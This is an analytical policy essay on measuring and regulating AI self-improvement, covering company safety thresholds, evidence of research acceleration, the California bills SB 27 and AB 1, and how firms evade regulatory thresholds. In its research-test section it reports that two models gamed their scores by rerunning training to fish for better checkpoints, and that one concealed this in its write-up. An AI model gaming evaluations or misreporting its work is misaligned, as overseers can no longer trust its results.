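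In the example with φ at 1.5, 35 months remain at the start, 17 when the growth rate has doubled and seven when it is five times the original. A regulator that needed a year of data to confirm the doubling would have five months left to act. But the regulator has to decide whether to wait without knowing whether φ is above or below 1. If it is below 1, waiting does no harm and an early trigger burdens companies needlessly.

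Companies face the same problem even with full access to their own data. In an October securities filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic added that this had happened before.

### How three companies define their thresholds

Leading developers publish safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Six of them, not including Meta's, list AI research or self-improvement among the risks they cover.

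OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the 2025 version that METR compared, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI thus tests for both capability and effect. At High, it requires security controls during development and full safeguards before deployment. It requires full safeguards during development only at Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. That is late for a risk that can arise entirely inside the company. In the example above, a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months would take up most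 of the last seven months.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level applies when Google has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", which leaves Google a good deal of discretion. The automation level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

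Anthropic's policy has changed most often. Until 2026 it included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. The present version took effect in July, according to Anthropic's list of versions. As Zinner describes this version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company can also meet the threshold by observing or expecting two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

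This second route applies only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. That last condition is the closest any of the three companies comes to asking whether φ exceeds 1, although it relies on judgment instead of measurement.

Anthropic clarified in April that the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which makes the threshold much higher. Suppose that half of past progress came from more compute and half from better methods. For progress to double while compute grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. In *AI is dramatically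 accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses this reasoning to estimate that labour has to speed up four- to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold once the easier discoveries have gone. She calls the estimate very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. A law that said only "AI doubles the rate of research" could therefore mean either doubled productivity or doubled progress, and these thresholds differ about fivefold in the labour speedup they require.

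On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company and the second a single model. A law about self-improvement should probably not assess models one at a time, because a company could meet the threshold through a series of models, none of which met it alone.

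SB 53 lets large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a law on self-improvement did the same, Anthropic would now have extra duties but Google would not. The difference could come from the wording of their policies as much as from their research.

### Evidence from research tests

A capability trigger needs a test that represents real research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes the nearest existing example, InnovationEval. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

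On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. This small gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to Sol. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention them in its write-up. A regulator that relied on a model's own account of a research test would have been badly misled, so any legal test of this kind needs people to check the results.

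The test also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, so their scores could no longer show whether they could invent the method. They still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that carrying out a known idea is also difficult. To test for invention, an agency would need a supply of good unpublished discoveries and researchers willing to keep them secret until the test was over.

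The two case studies by AI as Normal Technology found a similar limit. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

If the legal threshold required a model to match a recent human discovery unaided, neither model would have met it in October 2026. If it required 10% of the human gain, Sol would have met it. One discovery is a very small sample, though, and another might have suited the models better. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of this kind have no human baseline, or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that success on textbook problems may not carry over to highly optimised frontier algorithms. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,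 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### Evidence from AI-written code

The amount of code that AI writes is the most familiar sign of automation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Merged code is a better measure than code written because it has passed some form of acceptance. In a METR study published in March, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests.

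How much this speeds up research depends on how much coding contributes to it. If coding accounts for a third of research output in the usual economic formula, eight times as much code doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues from standard assumptions that the gain per researcher from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold, while others at METR disagree. In reply to Kwa, one person pointed out that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas, but good ideas don't become more common.

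The objection has a limit. If other work were a strict bottleneck and took half of researchers' time, that time could not all be freed, and useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise in code means either that the bottleneck is less strict than this or that much of the extra code has little value, and counting code cannot show which.

Judging by these figures, the share of code written by AI is no longer a useful threshold. Clark's account of AI writing, testing and checking code would fit any leading laboratory. A law could require regular reports of the share, since a sudden change might be informative, but reaching a trigger of 50% or even 80% would be little evidence of whether people still direct the research.

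Surveys of researchers are not much more reliable. METR cites self-reported gains of around twofold in its own work and around fourfold in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, and advises great caution about both. An experiment that compared researchers with and without AI would be more reliable but very difficult to run.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence for an effect trigger comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's performance data for released and unreleased models, its training compute and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training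 compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A legal threshold of two would be near the middle of that range, so the choice of benchmarks could decide whether the law applied. In August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a figure of 1.97, calculated from the private version of that report, and no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low.

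*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, so public data would have given a later warning. Applying an effect trigger would therefore require access to the company's unreleased models.

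There is more disagreement about what caused the speed-up than about whether it happened. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gained from the same technique later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, since it found acceleration in three of four measures and linked that acceleration to reasoning models.

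The explanation fits the timing well. METR's account is partly compatible with it, because METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and that AI assistance explains why the fast pace has continued. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the more important half of the argument. A company that wanted to avoid a legal threshold could make nostalgebraist's case in court, and a regulator without the internal data would struggle to answer it.

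### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss provide another measure of speed. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

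In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

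A sevenfold change would exceed any plausible effect threshold, but it compares a fast period with an unusually slow one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the company's progress came from later stages of training. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a self-improvement loop, and the loss figures alone cannot rule it out. If it is right, the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

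Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, the loss of OpenAI's models has broken from its earlier trend while two broad capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR presents the idea tentatively in a lightly reviewed note.

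A law that required developers to report when progress had doubled would apply to OpenAI on one measure but might not on another. The legislature would have to name the measure or let an agency choose it. Loss figures are also hard to compare across companies because they use different tokenisers and training data. Comparing each company with its own past avoids most of that problem, but it favours a company that was already progressing quickly when the law took effect.

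Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, laboratories would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The plan treats fast progress as a reason for caution whether people or AI produced it. Lorica notes Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

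### Who would measure it, and how quickly the effects would follow

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a federal body measure self-improvement. The METR assessment is a good argument for this. METR had unusual access, but only with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published. A federal body with legal powers could demand the same records from every large developer and apply one method to all of them. It would also have to protect the records, since Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up its competitors.

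Such a body should expect its forecasts to be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. An agency that relied on expert forecasts at the start of 2026 would probably have planned to begin measuring too late.

Some researchers doubt that faster AI research will change the world as quickly as one would expect from these numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital that gets a much better model still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers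 and its abilities on open-ended ones. The evidence supports them on this point, since METR's doubling concerns well-defined tasks and the models that failed Epoch AI's test were attempting something much more open-ended.

Their argument is strongest for benefits and harms that depend on wide adoption. If they are right, a government that detects a doubling of research speed may have years before most workplaces are affected, and rules on particular uses could take effect in that time. The argument is weaker for a capability that works as soon as one person uses it, such as finding flaws in software, and AI laboratories face fewer of the obstacles that slow hospitals down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

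## California's SB 27 and AB 1: rules for AI used in AI research

Two California bills would regulate AI research without first requiring proof that self-improvement has sped it up. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess the danger of self-improvement before they use a new model. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing that the largest developers devote to AI research and make them wait before using each new model in that research.

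Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Neither is law. Substantive work on them starts on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra now favour new AI rules, though that is not a promise to sign either bill.

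### AB 1: self-improvement as a catastrophic risk

AB 1 would toughen and rename SB 53. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would reach a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage and would come from a single incident in which a model does something on a short list. The list includes giving expert help with a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

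Self-improvement fits this definition of catastrophic risk poorly. A model that designs a better training method causes no immediate harm. If a model two generations later shut down a hospital network, a lawyer would have to argue that the first model had materially contributed to the attack. AB 1 would make that argument unnecessary by treating self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself.

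Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including self-improvement, both before using a model internally and before releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Before giving a new model to its research staff, a company would therefore have to consider how the model might speed up their work. The state would also assign evaluators to large developers. This could help a great deal, since most of the evidence about self-improvement is inside the companies, but the evaluators would have to decide how much AI involvement in research is dangerous. If the danger seemed too great, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

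AB 1 requires developers to manage the risk of self-improvement, but it defines frontier models by the size of the training run. A model just below the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would not qualify, even if its developer used it only to design a successor.

### What SB 27 would limit

SB 27's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". As Lifland and colleagues explain, this is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, the spending test covers a laboratory that sells nothing. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but has not named them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

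The first limit caps the share of a company's computing that goes to frontier AI R&D. Training runs, experiments and running AI agents all count toward the cap. An agent that uses little computing itself but starts an enormous training run would therefore use up a lot of the company's allowance.

The bill does not yet give a percentage for the cap. If it were 40%, a company with a million chips that used 60% of them for research would have to move 200,000 chips to other work. If its total computing doubled every year, it would be back to 600,000 research chips after seven months. A constant cap would keep the company's research computing about seven months behind where it would be without one. Cal OES would review the cap every quarter and could change it.

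The second limit is the deployment lag, a required wait before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. It applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and runs from the last change to the model's weights. During the wait, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier AI R&D, or use its outputs to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait.

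Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. From July, Cal OES could also restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety work. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. Cal OES would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

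Accounts of the bill differ on how the cap and the lag would start. Newsweek says Cal OES would have the power to impose them, while Lifland and colleagues say they would start on a fixed date. The second account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and comes from people who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. The difference matters because, if the limits depended on an official finding, a company could delay them by disputing that finding in court.

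Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they allocate computing power, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. Such estimates have been unreliable, but a sudden change in them might still be worth investigating.

### A model finished on 1 May

If a covered developer makes the last change to a new model's weights on 1 May 2027, and the legislature has chosen a 90-day wait, the wait ends on 30 July. The developer's position on 1 June would be as follows.

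| Use of the model on 1 June | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Selling access through a chatbot or an API | Yes |
| Testing it for dangerous abilities | Yes |
| Looking for security holes in the company's own servers | Yes |
| Training it further | Yes, but the 90 days start again |
| Writing code for the next model's training run | No |
| Running agents that plan and carry out training experiments | No |
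| Adopting a much better training method that it proposed | No |
| Drafting the company's invoices | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the rules allow AI to be used for invoices, because invoices are not among the permitted uses but the prohibition is about research. Lifland and colleagues think the definition of the lag is good but may be too vague to enforce.

Restarting the wait could discourage safety fixes. If the developer retrained the model on 15 June to make it refuse more requests for help with hacking, the wait for the new version would last until 13 September. The developer might keep an unmodified copy of the May version and start using it for research on 30 July. Customers would have the safer version while the developer's research agents ran on the older one. Legislators could avoid this by letting a model keep its original date after minor safety changes, but they would need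 to define "minor" carefully. Separate filters that screen a model's traffic do not change its weights, so a developer could improve them at any time without restarting the wait.

Most AI rules impose their heaviest duties when a model becomes public. Under SB 53, for example, a company can use a model internally for a year before it has to publish a transparency report. The deployment lag reverses this order, so on 1 June a hundred million people could be using the new model while only staff at the company that built it would be unable to use it for frontier AI research.

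That could also change when companies release models. At present a company can gain a research advantage by keeping its best model to itself for several months. The lag would remove that advantage during the wait, so the company would have more reason to earn money from the model at once. The public would then learn sooner what the best models can do. But the company would also have less reason to take its time testing before release, which is a good argument for passing AB 1's duties alongside the lag.

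### How much a wait would slow progress

The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI is already improving. In the simple model of self-improvement with φ = 1, progress is proportional to the capability of the AI that does the research. If a lag of L years makes companies use older AI, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cA(t − L)

Capability then grows exponentially at a rate g, where:

g = c × e^(−gL)

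Solving this for a 90-day lag gives the following results.

| Time for capability to double without the lag | Time with the lag | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 1.2 times |
| 37 days | 80 days | 2.2 times |
| 4 days | 30 days | 8 times |

The calculation assumes that new models arrive in a continuous stream and that AI does all the research. The figures would be different with human researchers and real models, which arrive every few months. But the pattern fits the view of Lifland and colleagues that the two limits complement each other. They expect the cap to slow companies immediately and the lag to matter most once AI has fully automated research.

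### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that companies would move their research to new models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which are exempt from the lag and might beat the older, larger ones available during the wait. The average rate of progress seems too slow for this. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 90 days of better methods are worth a factor of 6^(90/365), or about 1.6. A new model just under the threshold would match a three-month-old model trained with 1.6×10^25 operations, but not one trained with 10^26. A six-month wait would raise the figure only to 2.4×10^25. For the small model to beat much larger ones, efficiency would have to be improving considerably faster than it has on average, which is possible given the recent acceleration.

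A company could also use distillation, training a small model on the new large model's answers as if to make a cheaper product for customers, and then use the small model for research straight away. It is unclear whether the bill would allow this. If it would, the exemption could be a serious loophole even at the sixfold rate. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would not burden startups, because the lag applies only to companies that spend over $1 billion a year.

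The same threshold affects which companies count as very large, because only spending on R&D for models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. If a company spent $3 billion a year on research, but $2.2 billion of it went to models below the threshold, only $800 million would count, and neither the cap nor the lag would apply.

A developer could also get around the limits by outsourcing research. A startup could use a large developer's new model for AI research on 1 June, without waiting or using up the developer's allowance under the cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then obtain the results. For example, it could pay a small firm to run experiments with the model in June and July, then buy the results in August. A rule that treated commissioned research as the developer's own would cover this case. Stopping a developer from reading what independent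 researchers had published would be much harder, and also undesirable.

The cap also depends on how companies measure their computing. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose the method. Many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers, and runs only the customers' half at the lower precision. Research then uses 50% of the chips but only a third of the operations, so the company would comply with a 40% cap without reassigning any chips. Lifland and colleagues point out that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room for such choices, which makes the measure unfair as well as easy to manipulate. Counting chip-hours, weighted by a standard figure for each type of chip, would leave less room for manipulation.

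How a company labels its work could matter as much as the arithmetic. The lag allows a company to run a new model for safety and security, and much of that work also helps to build better models. An agent that looks for faults in the training software may find both a security hole and a way to train faster. The company could honestly record all of the agent's work as security work. Regulators would need to see what the company did with the faster training method, since the lag forbids using it to improve training.

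Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, although press accounts describe the reports as independently verified. Until then, Cal OES would have no power to audit the companies, and it could adjust the limits about six times using figures that only the companies had checked.

The penalties might not deter a large company either. The attorney general could seek a court order and a fine for each day of each violation. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. A daily fine of $1 million would add more than a third to the research costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, but less than 2% to those of a company that spends $20 billion. Whether the biggest developers obey the limits or pay the fines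 will therefore depend largely on the percentage.

### Objections to capping research

Some people in the industry support the general aim but doubt the method. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 and parts of SB 27 but worries about caps on a fraction of computing.

Such caps favor companies with customers. Under a 40% cap, a company that wanted to keep 600,000 chips on research would need 1.5 million chips in total. If it had a popular chatbot, it could use the other 900,000 to serve more people. A laboratory with no products would have to give 60% of its chips to safety work, rent them out or leave them idle, even if it did far less research. An absolute limit would treat the two companies alike, but regulators would have to adjust it constantly as chips improved. A fractional cap is better suited to protecting safety work's share of chips than to limiting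 the total amount of research.

Microsoft has instead proposed graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, in a white paper described by Newsweek. These would presumably become stricter as AI took over more of the work. SB 27's lag would be the same for any model above 10^25 operations, whether it barely helps researchers or could replace them. This uniform rule is cruder, but it does not depend on research tests that companies and regulators have struggled to make reliable.

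Mowshowitz argues that both bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. He is replying to the common criticism that AI regulation protects large companies from competition. His argument is convincing for the deployment lag, because for 90 days a startup could use a new model for research but the model's maker could not.

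Competition from outside California's reach is a harder problem. A foreign laboratory that faced no wait could use its newest models for research while the five covered companies used older ones. Becker answers that "we will not win the AI race" by building a system that people can neither understand nor control. This is a good reason not to race recklessly, but it does not show that California's limits would make foreign laboratories more careful.

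The sponsors have a better argument about competition among American companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that companies know of basic safety practices but are unwilling to risk falling behind by adopting them. A company that waited 90 days on its own would lose ground to the others, so one that wanted to be careful might prefer a law that made all five wait to a voluntary promise. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly welcomed the bills, though not on behalf of their employers.

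Lifland and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that SB 27 could do too little, too late. One of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers, and the others' medians fall later in 2027. Even if the bill took effect on 1 April, that could be only weeks before the development it is meant to slow. The April date is also optimistic, because California statutes normally take effect in the January after enactment. An April start would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

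These forecasts may be wrong, and the case for SB 27 depends on them more than the case for AB 1 does. An assessment before internal use is worthwhile whether self-improvement is one year away or ten. A limit on research also delays useful results, and that delay is easier to justify if the danger is close. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago because he feared it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the urgency justifies the risk. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 could gain a year or so for safety research and for national and international agreements, and they call that estimate quite optimistic.

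### A moratorium, and the risk of federal preemption

SB 11, introduced on the same day, would go further by imposing what Mowshowitz calls "an outright moratorium". It appears to be the bill from Senator Jerry McNerney that Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement.

A pause would avoid arguments about percentages and waiting periods, but its effect would depend on how it defined the work companies had to stop. If it covered every use of AI in AI research, companies would have to take coding assistants away from thousands of engineers. If it covered only research without human involvement, a company could get around it by having one person approve each experiment. SB 27's cap has less of this problem because it counts the computing used for AI research whether people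 or agents direct the work.

Congress could preempt all three bills by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A draft of the Great American AI Act, which no member has formally introduced, would override, for three years after enactment, state laws that specifically regulate developing AI models. A cap on training and experiments would almost certainly count as such a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models.

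The three main proposals before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place, so preemption is far from certain. But even a temporary override could defeat the purpose of SB 27. If Congress passed a three-year override in June 2027, California could not enforce the cap or the lag until June 2030, three years after the earliest date in the forecasts that make the bill seem urgent. A federal deployment lag would be better than a state one because it would clearly bind developers in every state. An override without a federal lag would let the largest companies use each new model for research on the day they finished it.

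## Avoiding a threshold, and drafting against it

To avoid a threshold, a developer can split an app in two, approve every visitor to a "restricted" service or relabel research as security work. A small change in one figure can save the developer a lot of money because some legal duties apply only above the threshold.

Suppose reporting and audits cost $10 million a year for any developer with revenue above $500 million, and a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. Growing from $500 million to $540 million would bring in $8 million of profit and $10 million of new costs, so the developer would do better to stop at $500 million. In general, stopping pays if:

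compliance cost > profit margin × revenue above the threshold

In this example, staying below the threshold is more profitable for any developer that would otherwise earn less than $550 million. A much larger company would rather grow and comply. If many companies reason this way, they cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

### French firms with 49 employees

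Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured the effect of these laws using the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates cover about 200,000 manufacturers.

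The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size rises. The French tax records showed a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, after which the curve continued at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of this break that the rules work like a 2.3% tax on labour, and that a firm would rather jump from 49 employees to about 59 than stop anywhere in between. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

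They also tested whether owners were avoiding the rules by splitting one firm into two. Independent firms showed the same break as subsidiaries, so splitting could not explain all of it. But the break was smaller when they added together each group's subsidiaries, which suggests that some groups had split their firms.

Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations*, treated the rules mainly as a one-off cost of about a year's pay for one employee. They estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues object that firms still bunched at 49 employees even when they had recently had 50 or more, and so had already paid any one-off cost.

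### Changing the figure without changing the firm

All of this assumes that firms that reported 49 employees on their tax returns really had 49. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked the returns against payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because they list each employee. When they recalculated firm size from the payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

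Many firms of all sizes miscounted their staff, so errors alone would be weak evidence that they were avoiding the threshold. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms also became more likely to undercount by just enough to report 49, leaving out one employee when they had 50, two when they had 51, and so on.

The false figure helped firms avoid their duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce did. The accompanying working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), explains that the legal headcount depended on contract details that neither staff nor outside unions could see. People therefore relied on the public figure from the tax return,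 where an error carried no tax penalty.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, partly because France employed 2,190 inspectors, but inspectors had little reason to check this number. Garicano and colleagues also found a weaker break in the payroll data and estimated similar costs from them, so the rules may have had some real effect on firm size. But the spike itself seems to be mostly a reporting effect, and Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

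Zalando's dispute with the European Commission over the Digital Services Act is a similar case in platform regulation. The company argued for a way of counting shoppers that would have put it below the Act's threshold, rather than turning shoppers away.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The French cost estimates are a poor guide to AI companies. France has enough firms for a gap in the size distribution to be visible, while California's SB 27 would cover about five developers. If one of them stayed below a threshold, no statistical test could show whether it did so on purpose. A company that spends $20 billion a year on research is also unlikely to shrink to avoid a reporting requirement.

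A single training run is much easier to shrink than a company. A developer that planned to use 1.05×10^26 operations could stop at a threshold of 10^26, and if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, ten days of better methods would make up the difference. At that rate, cutting a run from 2×10^26 to 10^26 would set the developer back almost five months, which is a serious loss in a competitive market. Developers are therefore most likely to shrink runs that would end just above the threshold.

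The finding about misreporting applies more directly, because developers calculate training compute, active users and the share of chips used for research from their own records. It has little bearing on open weights, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. Zalando's dispute is the closer comparison for user counts, because it concerned one large company and a number with several defensible values.

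### Adding up and averaging

An aggregation rule prevents a developer from staying under a threshold by moving half its revenue into a subsidiary. California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both add a developer's figures to those of its affiliates. But a group's size may have little to do with AI. If a carmaker with $40 billion in revenue owned a laboratory with $10 million, the laboratory would count as "large" in California as soon as it began training a frontier model. That may be acceptable, since the parent can afford the compliance costs. The rule also misses two companies that cooperate closely under a contract, because neither controls the other.

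Averaging makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving revenue or spending between months, but it delays coverage. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer with $490 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028. The July FRONTIER Act uses a total for the preceding 36 months, recalculated monthly. A new laboratory that spent $50 million a month would reach the bill's $1 billion spending threshold after 20 months.

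A badly designed measurement period creates a loophole. In France, the main duties used to apply once a firm had employed at least 50 people for 12 of the previous 36 months. A 2019 law made some duties, including profit-sharing, depend on having at least 50 employees for five years in a row. Read literally, this lets a firm restart the count by dropping to 49 in the fifth year. A five-year test would also be too slow for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old. A running total is harder to manipulate because one month of low output does not erase the months before it.

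### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from, measured developers by revenue alone, so it would not have covered a laboratory that had investors but no sales. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives narrowed this gap by adding a bottom tier with no revenue test and by counting spending in the higher tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
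|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
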